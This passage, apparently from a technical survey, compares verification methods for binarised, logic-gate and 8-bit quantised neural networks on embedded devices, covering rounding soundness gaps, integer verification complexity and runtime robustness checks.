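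Jia and Rinard instead give each weight a separate trainable mask that switches it on or off. With these masks, the shares of zeros in those three layers were 91%, 90% and 83%. The total share of zeros rose only from 81% to 84%, but the mean solving time on 40 test images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds. Natural accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point.

That was not enough for a larger network, so they also penalised high thresholds. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when at most $b$ of its conditions hold. The solver knows that the output is 0 as soon as it has found $b + 1$ true conditions, so a small $b$ settles the neuron early. The penalty, with a strength $\eta$, is

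$$\eta\,\max(0,\ b - 5)$$

On a CIFAR-10 network trained for 8/255, it cut the average threshold from 124 to 2 and the mean solving time from 206 to 0.009 seconds. This time, natural accuracy fell sharply, from 53.91% to 35.17%.

Adversarial training also needed changes. A one-bit activation has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training has to use the gradient of a smoother function instead. With the usual substitute, a CIFAR-10 network had 22.79% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but exact verification showed that its true robust accuracy was 11.13%. Jia and Rinard chose a substitute that made PGD as strong as possible, and added adversarial examples found by the verifier. This raised the true robust accuracy to 22.55%.

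### What the speed costs

Jia and Rinard compared EEV with the published results of Xiao and colleagues for real-valued networks of the same layout. These are the figures for the small architecture, where the time covers both setting up and solving the problem for one image:

| Test | Time, binarised | Time, real-valued | Natural, binarised | Natural, real-valued | Certified, binarised | Certified, real-valued |
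|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.016 s | 5.47 s | 97.44% | 98.68% | 89.29% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.015 s | 7.12 s | 94.31% | 97.33% | 66.42% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.027 s | 66.08 s | 46.58% | 61.12% | 26.13% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.033 s | 60.67 s | 37.75% | 40.45% | 18.93% | 20.27% |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, verifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take less than five minutes, compared with more than a week for a real-valued network. However, the real-valued times come from a 2018 verifier, and current verifiers are much faster.

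Jia and Rinard describe the certified accuracy as comparable in most cases. That is fair for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but at 2/255 the binarised network's certified accuracy is 20 points lower. A better verifier can't close this gap, because EEV settled every image and 26.13% is therefore the network's true robust accuracy. One-bit arithmetic seems to be a large part of the problem. Without any robustness training, the same small binarised network reached only 55.22% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Xiao and colleagues' real-valued version reached 64.64% even after adversarial training.

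Training for a larger radius recovers some certified accuracy. The small network trained at 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 32.18% at 2/255, six points more than the one trained at 2/255, but its natural accuracy is only 37.75%.

Some of the speed probably comes from the network rounding each pixel coarsely before using it. On MNIST the rounding step is 0.61, which leaves three levels. A black pixel that an attacker brightens by 0.3 still rounds to black, so the attacker can't change most of the rounded image and the solver has much less to search. The certificate remains valid because the rounding is part of the network, but the device has to round in the same way.

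EEV's advantages are an exact verdict on every image and a very small model. The small CIFAR-10 network takes about 27 KB at one bit per weight, or 54 KB with a second bit to mark the zeros. Speed alone is a weak reason to binarise, since interval bounds already give quick certificates for an IBP-trained ReLU network.

Boolean logic also makes it easy to verify combinations of networks. Jia and Rinard paired two binarised MNIST networks and rejected any input on which the networks disagreed, so an attacker had to push both to the same wrong class. At a radius of 0.3, an attack could succeed on 17.21% of images, compared with 33.58% and 22.41% for the networks separately. The attacker can still cause a rejection, which may be harmful on some devices.

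### Annealing machines

Two papers from 2026 hand the search to special hardware. An Ising machine looks for the lowest-energy state of many interacting two-valued variables. Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, put a binarised network into this form by giving each neuron a penalty. For the three-input neuron above, with conditions $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, output $y$ and a helper bit $a$, the penalty is

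$$(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 - 2y - a)^2$$

The penalty can reach zero only if $y$ is the correct output. For example, if two conditions hold, the only solution is $y = 1$ and $a = 0$. Further penalties require the class to change and limit the number of flipped pixels. A state with no penalty is therefore an adversarial example.

On a tiny two-class MNIST network, Fujitsu's Digital Annealer satisfied all 1,273 constraints in 0.37 seconds, while Gurobi took 61 seconds. A D-Wave quantum annealer, whose qubits have fewer connections than this problem needs, satisfied only 356.

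In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) design a chip that anneals inside its own memory, using noise from memory cells read at low voltage. They project that it would take 114 milliseconds on a problem that takes a workstation 20 seconds, a speed-up of 178 times. They base this projection on scaling up an earlier chip for the travelling salesman problem. Their largest case has 1,066 variables.

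Neither system is an exact verifier, because a failed search does not prove that an input is robust. Vadlamani and colleagues' method is an attack, because it accepts states that break some constraints and runs the network on each candidate to check whether the prediction changes.

The networks are also poor classifiers. The ten-class networks of Singh and colleagues were 41% to 66% accurate on simplified MNIST images. The two-class networks of Vadlamani and colleagues were 16% to 70% accurate, when guessing would give about 50%. Neither paper compares its hardware with a SAT solver such as EEV's, which in 2020 had already reached an answer for every image in the MNIST test set, for networks with 97% accuracy.

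### Learning a circuit

Each neuron in a logic gate network takes two bits and applies one of the 16 possible two-input Boolean functions, such as AND, OR or XOR. The wiring is random and fixed, so training only chooses the gates, and the trained network has no weights.

A choice between gates has no gradient, so training replaces each gate with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of AND, which becomes the product $a_1 a_2$. OR becomes $a_1 + a_2 - a_1 a_2$, and XOR becomes $a_1 + a_2 - 2a_1 a_2$. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.4, the three formulas give 0.36, 0.94 and 0.58.

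During training, a neuron outputs an average of all 16 formulas, weighted by learned probabilities. If the probabilities were 70% for AND, 20% for OR and 10% for XOR, it would output about 0.50. After training, it keeps only the most probable gate, here AND. For images, *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes small trees of gates that work like convolutional filters, applied to one patch of the image at a time.

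The finished network is a digital circuit, and Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, pass it to an ordinary SAT solver. A two-input gate has four rows in its truth table, and each row gives one clause, so a network of 900 gates needs at most 3,600 clauses. An AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $c$ needs only three:

$$(\neg c \lor a) \land (\neg c \lor b) \land (c \lor \neg a \lor \neg b)$$

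The network counts bits only at the end. Its last layer has a block of bits for each class, and the network predicts the class with the most ones. To compare two classes, Kresse and colleagues add a sorting network, a fixed circuit that moves all the ones in a block to the front. One class then scores at least as high as another if its sorted block has a one everywhere the other's does.

### Robustness for every input

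A local certificate covers the neighbourhood of one test input. Kresse and colleagues prove global robustness, which covers every pair of similar inputs, including ones that nobody has collected. A useful classifier can't satisfy this everywhere, because some similar inputs must lie on opposite sides of a class boundary. Kresse and colleagues therefore require it only for confident answers.

Confidence here is the winning class's share of all the ones in the output. If one class has 120 ones and the other has 30, the confidence is 80%. For a threshold $\kappa$, the property is

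$$\text{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all similar } x \text{ and } x'$$

The solver receives two copies of the circuit and looks for two similar inputs that get different answers, at least one of them above the threshold. If it proves that no such pair exists, the property holds. Kresse and colleagues repeat this with different thresholds to find the lowest one at which the property holds, to within 0.05. A device could then count the circuit's output bits for a new input to tell whether the guarantee covers it.

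Their inputs are tables of personal data. They divide each numerical feature into at most 20 bands, and two inputs are similar if every numerical feature differs by at most $\epsilon$ bands and every categorical feature is the same. The five datasets were German Credit, Law School, COMPAS (criminal records), Adult (incomes) and a version of Adult with five income classes. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates.

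They first checked a related property, global fairness, in which only a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity may change. Within eight hours, the solver found a threshold for every network except those for German Credit with more than 100 gates per layer. German Credit has 16 features, while the other tests have 7 to 9. Input size and the width of the last layer both seem to greatly affect how hard verification is. On Adult, widening the last layer to 300 gates gave 83.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for widening the earlier layers instead, but it made verification much slower.

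Some of the robustness guarantees are empty. On Adult, when numeric features could move by four or five bands, no input reached the confidence threshold that the solver found, so the proof is valid but covers none of the answers the network can give.

### Which design fits which device?

| | ReLU network with stable neurons | Binarised network | Logic gate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one proof covers | one test input | one test input | all inputs above a confidence threshold |
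| Time for a proof | 5 to 66 s | 0.015 to 0.033 s | seconds to over 8 hours |
| Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 45.93% | 26.13% | not tested |
| Approximate storage | 215 KB | 27 to 54 KB | 3 KB |

The times for the first two designs come from the small networks of Xiao and colleagues and of Jia and Rinard. The logic gate proofs are slower, but a developer needs only one successful search per network, whereas the other designs need a new proof for every input. The storage figure for the ReLU network assumes 8-bit weights, so the stored network differs from the one the verifier checked. The figure for the logic gate network assumes 900 gates at three bytes each.

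A microcontroller can run any of them. The ReLU network needs ordinary integer multiplication, and the binarised one, apart from its first layer, needs only bitwise operations and counting. A logic gate network fits best on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a developer can rewire, because each learned gate can become part of the hardware. A microcontroller has to run the gates as instructions, but 900 gates take very little time.

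For a camera, a ReLU network is still the best choice of the three, preferably with certified training, because the binarised network loses too much accuracy and Kresse and colleagues have not yet tested logic gates on images. Logic gates look more promising for a device that reads a few sensors, because a developer could divide each reading into bands, as Kresse and colleagues did with income data. However, they did not test sensor data, and the German Credit results suggest that even 16 features may be too many.

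## Does the proof hold for the integer code on the device?

A proof covers only the arithmetic that the verifier analysed. CROWN and most branch-and-bound verifiers analyse networks of real numbers, but a microcontroller usually multiplies 8-bit integers and rounds after every layer. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, point out that verifying the real-valued network gives no formal guarantee about the quantised one. A developer can instead verify the integer network directly, which is practical for a small device because integer arithmetic is completely predictable. However, certified training is less developed for integer networks than for real-valued ones.

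### How 8-bit inference works

Quantisation stores each weight as an integer, with a scale factor that many weights share. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.437 becomes the integer 44, which stands for 0.44. Developers can round the weights after ordinary training or include the rounding in training so that the network adapts to it.

The device computes each hidden neuron in three steps:

$$a = \sum_j w_j x_j + b, \qquad c = \lfloor M a \rfloor, \qquad y = \max(0,\ \min(255,\ c))$$

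The device first multiplies the integer inputs by the integer weights and adds up the products and a constant. This sum is too large for 8 bits, so the device keeps it in a wider variable, commonly 32 bits. It then multiplies the sum by a fixed factor $M$ to return to the 8-bit scale, and rounds down to a whole number. $M$ is typically a half, a quarter or another power of one half, because the device can then shift the bits instead of multiplying. Finally, it clamps the result, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 255 with 255.

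The lower limit acts as the ReLU, but a real-valued ReLU network has no upper limit or rounding. The result is a step function with up to 256 levels rather than the two straight pieces of a ReLU.

### A proof that rounding breaks

Take a network with one input, a pixel $x$ between 0 and 255, and two hidden neurons with weights 21 and 27. Let $M = 1/64$ and let the margin be $m = 4h_1 - 3h_2 - 2$. Without rounding, the neurons output $21x/64$ and $27x/64$, so the margin is $3x/64 - 2$, which is positive for every grey level from 43 upwards. If the pixel is 77, CROWN would certify the real-valued network at a radius of 34 grey levels.

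The integer network fails at a radius of one:

| Pixel | $21x/64$ | $h_1$ | $27x/64$ | $h_2$ | Real margin | Integer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 24.94 | 24 | 32.06 | 32 | 1.56 | −2 |
| 77 | 25.27 | 25 | 32.48 | 32 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 78 | 25.59 | 25 | 32.91 | 32 | 1.66 | 2 |

At 76, rounding lowers the first neuron's output by 0.94 and the second's by 0.06. The last layer multiplies these losses by 4 and −3, so they lower the margin by 3.56, more than the 1.56 available.

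The example exaggerates the effect because its hidden values are around 30, which makes a rounding step relatively large. A layer that used the whole range up to 255 would lose proportionally less. But the problem also occurs in less contrived networks. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in 2020 that quantisation can make a network vulnerable to attack even if a verifier had already proved it robust. They first built a small network that met or broke its specification depending on the numerical precision, and then, as Henzinger and colleagues report, observed the same discrepancy in networks found in practice.

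### Interval bounds through the rounding

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, adapt IBP to the integer rule. The adaptation is simple because rescaling, rounding down and clamping all have the property that made the ReLU easy, which is that the output never falls when the input rises. The method computes the centre $\mu'$ and radius $r'$ of each sum as before, then applies the integer steps to both ends:

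$$\underline{y} = \max\big(0, \min(255, \lfloor M(\mu' - r') \rfloor)\big), \qquad \overline{y} = \max\big(0, \min(255, \lfloor M(\mu' + r') \rfloor)\big)$$

In the example, with pixels from 76 to 78, the first sum lies between 1,596 and 1,638, so $h_1$ is 24 or 25. The second lies between 2,052 and 2,106, so $h_2$ is 32. The margin is therefore at least $4 \times 24 - 3 \times 32 - 2 = -2$, which the device reaches at 76.

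Training on these bounds needs a gradient, and a staircase has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Lechner and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, a standard trick in which the forward pass rounds and the backward pass acts as if it had not, treating the gradient of the rounding as 1. They treat the rounding of the weights in the same way. The training loss is

$$L = \sum_{j \ne y} \max(0,\ -\underline{m}_j)$$

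where $\underline{m}_j$ is the lower bound on the margin over class $j$. Unlike the cross-entropy loss in ordinary IBP training, it drops to zero as soon as the bounds prove the image robust, so it doesn't push the margins any further.

### Splitting that has to end

Interval arithmetic combined with input splitting can verify an integer network exactly. A box of integer inputs contains finitely many images, so after enough splits each box contains a single image, for which the interval bounds are exact. With real-valued inputs, the bounds can stay loose however many times the verifier splits a box. Lechner and colleagues prove the integer result and implement the method on a graphics card. Their branch-and-bound verifier computes interval bounds, searches for counterexamples with PGD and splits each undecided box along its widest side.

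For a pixel of 85 and a radius of one, the example network has integer margins of 1, 1 and 2 at pixel values 84, 85 and 86. The interval bound over the whole range is −2, because it combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$. Splitting the range between 85 and 86 raises the bounds to 1 and 2, which completes the proof.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and at a radius of four grey levels each can take up to nine values, which allows up to $10^{748}$ images. The guarantee that the search ends therefore has little practical value for images of this size. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, splitting reduced the share of undecided images only from 3.51% to 3.47% on MNIST and from 19.23% to 18.51% on Fashion-MNIST. Almost all the proofs came from the first box, before any splitting, and so were due to the training. Like other forms of input splitting, this one might help much more on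 a network with only a few inputs, but Lechner and colleagues did not test such a network.

### Results on digits, clothes and photographs

Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit convolutional networks for a radius of four grey levels. For CIFAR-10 they tried three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small:

| Test | Natural accuracy | Certified at 1 grey level | Certified at 4 grey levels |
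|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, medium weight decay | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weak weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The results in the first two rows were a large advance for integer networks. At four grey levels, the verifier of Henzinger and colleagues had certified 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST, for smaller networks. Still, four grey levels is a small change to an MNIST digit. The real-valued CNN7 networks in *CTBENCH* reached 98.52% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. The table's Fashion-MNIST figure is uncertain because the verifier left 18.51% of the images undecided, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 78%.

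On CIFAR-10, training produced either an accurate network with no certificates or a certifiable one that misclassified most photographs. Lechner and colleagues attributed this to the clamp. Suppose a neuron normally outputs 100, but its interval before clamping runs from −500 to 700. Clamping turns this into 0 to 255. A small change in the weights might improve the interval to −490 to 690, but the clamped ends would still be 0 and 255. The gradient is therefore zero, and training has no signal to keep narrowing the interval. The straight-through estimator doesn't help because it bypasses only the rounding.

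A real-valued ReLU also loses its gradient at the lower end, but never at the upper end. Strong weight decay keeps the intervals inside the range by keeping the weights small, but this also makes the network a poor classifier. Larger networks had the same problem, even on MNIST. Lechner and colleagues suggest letting the range adapt to the intervals during training. Shi and colleagues' methods for keeping early intervals narrow might also help, since they address the cause of the same explosion.

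### Training for certification and compression together

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduces CACTUS, which trains one network to stay certifiable after compression. At each step, CACTUS averages the losses of the full network and a compressed version. Each loss combines ordinary cross-entropy with SABR, which propagates a small box around an adversarial example.

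For pruning, the compressed version is the same network with some weights set to zero, so gradients can pass through it. For quantisation, CACTUS replaces rounding with an attack that searches for the most damaging change of at most $\eta$ to each weight, and trains the network to withstand it. Rounding to multiples of a step $q$ moves each weight by at most $q/2$. If $q/2 \le \eta$, the rounded network is one of the candidates in that search, so its loss can't exceed the worst loss over all of them.

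That argument depends on the search finding the worst change, which gradient steps may miss. It also covers only the weights, not the rounding and clamping of values between layers.

Xu and Singh compared CACTUS with plain SABR and their own reproduction of quantisation-aware IBP, all on CNN7 with 8-bit integers:

| Test | SABR: natural | SABR: certified | Quantisation-aware IBP: natural | Quantisation-aware IBP: certified | CACTUS: natural | CACTUS: certified |
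|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93.45% | 56.14% | 99.12% | 95.21% | 98.45% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.25% | 15.23% | 95.67% | 91.24% | 96.07% | 92.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.28% | 17.86% | 64.47% | 56.90% | 71.24% | 58.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.18% | 1.12% | 32.57% | 20.75% | 49.38% | 28.81% |

Before quantisation, the SABR network certified 62.83% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, so rounding appears to invalidate most of its certificates. CACTUS started slightly lower, at 60.73%, and lost only 2.4 percentage points.

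SABR's loss is suspiciously large, however. The same network's natural accuracy fell from 79.21% to 67.18% when Xu and Singh converted it to 16-bit floating point, a format that usually changes a network's answers very little. Their conversion may have been unusually harsh, which would exaggerate the advantage of CACTUS. The reproduced quantisation-aware IBP also did far better on CIFAR-10 than the original. CNN7's batch normalisation keeps intervals centred, which may have prevented the clamping problem.

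Raising $\eta$ reduces the certified accuracy lost in converting to integers, but it also lowers certified accuracy at full precision. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an $\eta$ of 0.1 gave 36.27% certified accuracy at full precision but only 16.72% with 8-bit integers. An $\eta$ of 0.25 gave 32.65% and 28.81%. At 1, both fell to about 15%, because the network had to tolerate changes much larger than rounding causes.

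CACTUS also gave higher certified accuracy than SABR after pruning. When Xu and Singh removed 70% of CNN7 by deleting whole filters, the CACTUS network had 61.63% certified and 76.37% natural accuracy at 2/255, compared with 54.92% and 71.62% for SABR. The remaining 30% of the weights would still take about 5 MB.

The certificates come from alpha-beta-CROWN, which analyses real-valued arithmetic, so they probably apply to a network with rounded weights and real-valued activations. That network is closer to the device than the original network, but it is not the integer code that the device runs. CACTUS is best seen as a way to train a network that should tolerate quantisation. A developer would still need to verify the integer version afterwards.

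### The implementation gap

Running the network in floating point doesn't avoid these problems, because floating-point numbers also have limited precision and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics cards and optimised libraries change the order to suit the hardware, sometimes from one run to the next.

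Verifier designers usually take care that rounding inside the verifier doesn't invalidate its bounds on the real-valued network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call such a verifier theoretically sound and prove that it need not be practically sound, meaning that its bounds may fail to contain the output of the deployed network. The proof needs only a sum of fixed numbers. If the device may add them in any order, then for some inputs and some order chosen by the verifier, the computed interval misses a result that the device can produce. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the bounds would still describe the real-valued network and the device would still compute something else.

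Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including Beta-CROWN and the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. None was sound in practice, because all of them missed cases in which the deployed network could behave differently from its mathematical model. Szász and colleagues designed their networks to expose this difference, so the experiment shows that a malicious supplier could exploit it, but not how often an honestly trained network's certificate would fail to hold after deployment.

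For ordinary networks, the gap between the real-valued network and its floating-point code may be small. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks from the verification competition into C code with 32-bit floating-point numbers. The competition's verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 of the cases, and in 206 of them a counterexample still worked in the C code. This result doesn't directly test proofs, which can fail because of a single input. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for a network that a verifier had proved robust, by exploiting small numerical differences between the real-valued and floating-point versions.

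Szász and colleagues also show that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the device always adds in the same known order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding rules. They expect that any practically sound verifier will need similarly strong assumptions about the device.

### Does a microcontroller meet the condition?

Integer code on a single-core microcontroller meets the condition more easily than floating-point code. Integer addition is exact, so the order of the additions doesn't matter as long as the sum fits in its variable. An optimised library can add several products at once or go through the weights backwards without changing the total.

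A short calculation shows whether the sum fits. The product of an activation of up to 255 and an 8-bit weight is at most 32,640 in size, so a signed 32-bit variable can hold the sum of more than 65,000 such products. The largest sum in the MLPerf Tiny autoencoder has 640 products and a constant. A narrower variable would be risky, particularly with saturating addition, which stops at the largest value that fits, so the result can depend on the order of the terms. In a signed 8-bit variable, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right, because the first sum stops at 127, but 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100.

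The verifier has to copy exactly how the device rescales, rounds and clamps the sum. The example network rounds down, which gives a margin of −2 at a pixel value of 76. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give a margin of 2, so a verifier that rounded that way would wrongly certify a radius of one at 77. If the library stores an approximation of $M$, the verifier has to use the same approximation. Ties are common between integer scores, so the verifier also has to count a margin of zero as a failure unless it copies the device's tie-breaking rule.

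The verifier's own arithmetic could also introduce rounding errors that the device doesn't make. Graphics cards often compute in 32-bit floating point, which represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million, and a sum of 515 of the largest products exceeds that. Computing the bounds in integers or in 64-bit floating point avoids these errors.

A developer can test the verifier's model of the code by running the same inputs through the model and the code and comparing every intermediate value, which should match to the last bit. Rounding down and rounding to nearest give different results for about half of all unclamped values, so this test would reveal a wrong rounding mode at once, but it could miss a fault that affects only rare values. Floating-point steps outside the network, such as computing sound features from a recording, need a separate analysis.

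Binarised networks and logic gate circuits have less of this problem, because their verifiers already work on the bits that the device computes.

### Is integer verification harder in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2020 that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Since verifying real-valued networks is NP-complete, the result seemed to show that rounding makes verification harder.

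Alsmann and colleagues show that this reading is wrong for the usual properties. The 2020 proof uses bit-vector specifications, which can state conditions on individual output bits. It also takes the number of bits as a separate input, written in binary. Writing one million in binary takes only 20 digits, but the problem can then involve numbers a million bits long. Even a single counterexample may therefore be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, and the proof builds neurons that use numbers of this length.

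The PSPACE result depends on both conditions. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification with linear specifications is NP-complete even if the number of bits is a separate input. Verification with bit-vector specifications is NP-complete if the network is already quantised, because the network's weights then take up at least as much space as the numbers it computes with. Local robustness is a linear specification and a device's network is already quantised, so neither condition is met and the PSPACE result doesn't apply.

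Membership in NP is also easier to see than for real-valued networks, because an adversarial example is just a short list of bytes.

Exact verifiers for integer networks have been slower. Linear programming suits a function with two straight pieces much better than a staircase function, so Giacobbe and colleagues encoded each bit of the computation for an SMT solver. According to Lechner and colleagues, this took more than three hours per image on average for an 8-bit network. Henzinger and colleagues made the approach up to a thousand times faster by fixing values that bounds had already determined, using no more bits per variable than necessary, and removing redundant calculations. Verifying their 6-bit networks took an average of 90 seconds per image on MNIST and 49 on Fashion-MNIST.

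### Bounding the quantisation error

Another option is to keep the real-valued proof and add a safety allowance. If $E$ is a proven upper limit on how far quantisation can lower the margin anywhere in the ball, then

$$m_{\text{integer}}(x') \ \ge\ m_{\text{real}}(x') - E$$

and the integer network is robust wherever the real margin exceeds $E$. In the example, rounding down lowers $h_1$ by less than 1, which lowers the margin by less than 4. Any loss in $h_2$ only raises it. The real margin is at least 4 for pixels of 128 and above, so certificates carry over to the device there. For a pixel of 85 with a radius of one, the real margin is about 2 and this method fails, although the integer network is robust. The allowance has to cover the worst combination of rounding errors, which may never occur.

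Finding a small $E$ is difficult for a network with many layers. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, describe the possible values of each neuron by a zonotope, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms between −1 and 1. Neurons can share noise terms, so opposite effects cancel as they do in CROWN. For each quantised neuron, they enclose the staircase graph of rounding and clamping between two parallel lines, which adds one new noise term instead of two. Where no clamping occurs, rounding to the nearest whole number stays within half a unit of the line $y = x$. A slower version adds linear constraints that exclude impossible values.

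They tested ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The comparison was with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, an earlier tool for the same problem. A smaller width means a tighter bound on the error:

| Radius (inputs in steps of 1/256) | Width, constrained zonotopes | Width, QEBVerif | Time, constrained zonotopes | Time, QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 0.09 s | 0.42 s |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 0.17 s | 0.49 s |
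| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 | 0.41 s | 0.61 s |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 | 0.69 s | 0.66 s |

The new method is better at the two smallest radii and worse at the others. Its bounds grow about 500-fold as the radius rises from 3 to 26. Most of the width at large radii must come from loose relaxations rather than quantisation, because at a radius of 19, changing from 6 to 10 bits altered the bounds by less than 0.3%, although it made each rounding step sixteen times smaller. An allowance of this kind looks useful for small balls around an input, where it takes very little computation. QEBVerif can also refine its bounds with mixed-integer programming, but takes much longer.

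### Checking the C code

The most direct approach is to verify the program that the device runs. Software verifiers already search ordinary C programs for bugs such as overflows. A developer can state robustness as an assumption about the input and an assertion about the output, then use the verifier to search for an input that violates the assertion.

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, verified networks implemented in fixed-point code, in which integers stand for fractions. In their two-neuron example, the output must be at least 2.7. It is 2.745 in exact arithmetic but about 2.69 with six bits for the fraction. Their method bounds each variable with interval analysis, simplifies the program, replaces complicated activation functions with lookup tables, and then passes the result to an SMT solver. It verified networks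 with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

General-purpose software verifiers do much worse. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They generated some of the networks with microcontroller libraries. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. More than a fifth of the verdicts were wrong, so these tools cannot yet be relied on for certificates. The tools also could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

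The same benchmark shows why developers should check the code. Interval bounds assume that an activation function never falls when its input rises. SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, has this property in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating point it gives 0.9375 at 15 and a slightly smaller value at 15.000003. An 8-bit activation function has at most 256 possible inputs, so a developer can check all of them.

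The benchmark covers floating-point code only. Integer code with ReLUs avoids floating-point rounding and the maths library, two sources of difficulty for these tools, but the number of neurons remains a problem. For networks the size of those in MLPerf Tiny, a more realistic plan is to verify an exact integer model with a specialised neural network verifier and check that the model matches the C code.

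## Can the device check each input as it arrives?

Certifying a network on a test set before shipping gives only an average. If the certified accuracy is 64%, the picture a device's camera has just taken may belong to the other 36%. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, call test-set certification "offline" and point out that even the average holds only if inputs in the field come from the same distribution as the test set. In online certification, the device tries to prove robustness for each input it receives. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes using such a check to decide which inputs to trust.

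### What a pass proves

The device receives only $x'$, which an attacker may have altered from the clean input $x$. If the attacker changed each value by at most $\epsilon$, then $x$ lies in the $\epsilon$-ball around $x'$. If a verifier proves that the network assigns the same class to every input in that ball, then $x$ and $x'$ have the same class, so the attacker has not changed the answer. The proof needs neither the label nor $x$.

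Somebody may have manipulated an input without changing its class, so Lorenz and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe such a certificate as a guarantee that nobody manipulated the input. As with any certificate, the answer may still be wrong, and a pass proves nothing about changes larger than $\epsilon$.

### Why an attacked input can fail

An attacked input can fail the check even when its clean original was robust at the same radius. The running example, with margin $2.5 - \max(0, x_1+x_2) - \max(0, x_1-x_2)$, is robust at (0, 0) up to a radius of 1.25. Suppose the device checks a radius of 1 and the attacker sends (1, 0). The answer is still correct there, with a margin of 0.5. But the ball around (1, 0) includes (2, 0), where the margin is −1.5, so the check fails.

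With a radius of 0.6, no attack from (0, 0) can make an exact check fail. Every point in the new ball is within $\epsilon$ of $x'$, which is itself within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so

$$B_\epsilon(x') \subseteq B_{2\epsilon}(x)$$

If the network is robust at $x$ for twice the radius, its class is constant over the larger ball and therefore over the smaller one.

This condition is also necessary. If some input within $2\epsilon$ of $x$ has a different class, the attacker can send the point halfway between them. The ball around that point contains both inputs, so no sound verifier can pass it. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that every defence that checks local robustness has this weakness, whether or not its verifier is exact, and demonstrates such attacks on state-of-the-art certified defences.

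If a device ran the MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.4 and checked each input exactly at a radius of 0.2, it would classify correctly and accept about 96% of clean digits. An attacker could force enough rejections to reduce that to about 85%, the certified accuracy at 0.4.

Among incomplete verifiers, interval bounds guarantee that an image certified at $2\epsilon$ will pass at $\epsilon$ after any permitted attack, because they never get looser when the box shrinks. CROWN doesn't guarantee this, because its bounds can get looser. For example, if the sum entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 0.9, CROWN uses a flat lower line and bounds the output below by 0. If the range shrinks to between −0.8 and 0.9, CROWN switches to a line of slope 1 and the lower bound falls to −0.8.

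### What to do when the check fails

A failed check is weak evidence of an attack, since many clean inputs also fail, but the device must still respond. Lorenz and colleagues divide the possible responses into those that reduce accuracy and those that reduce availability. The first group includes falling back on a simpler but more robust model, a hand-written rule or a fixed answer. The second includes refusing access, stopping a vehicle, running a slower verifier or asking a person.

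If a share $a$ of inputs fails, the average usefulness $u$ and cost $c$ of the whole system are

$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

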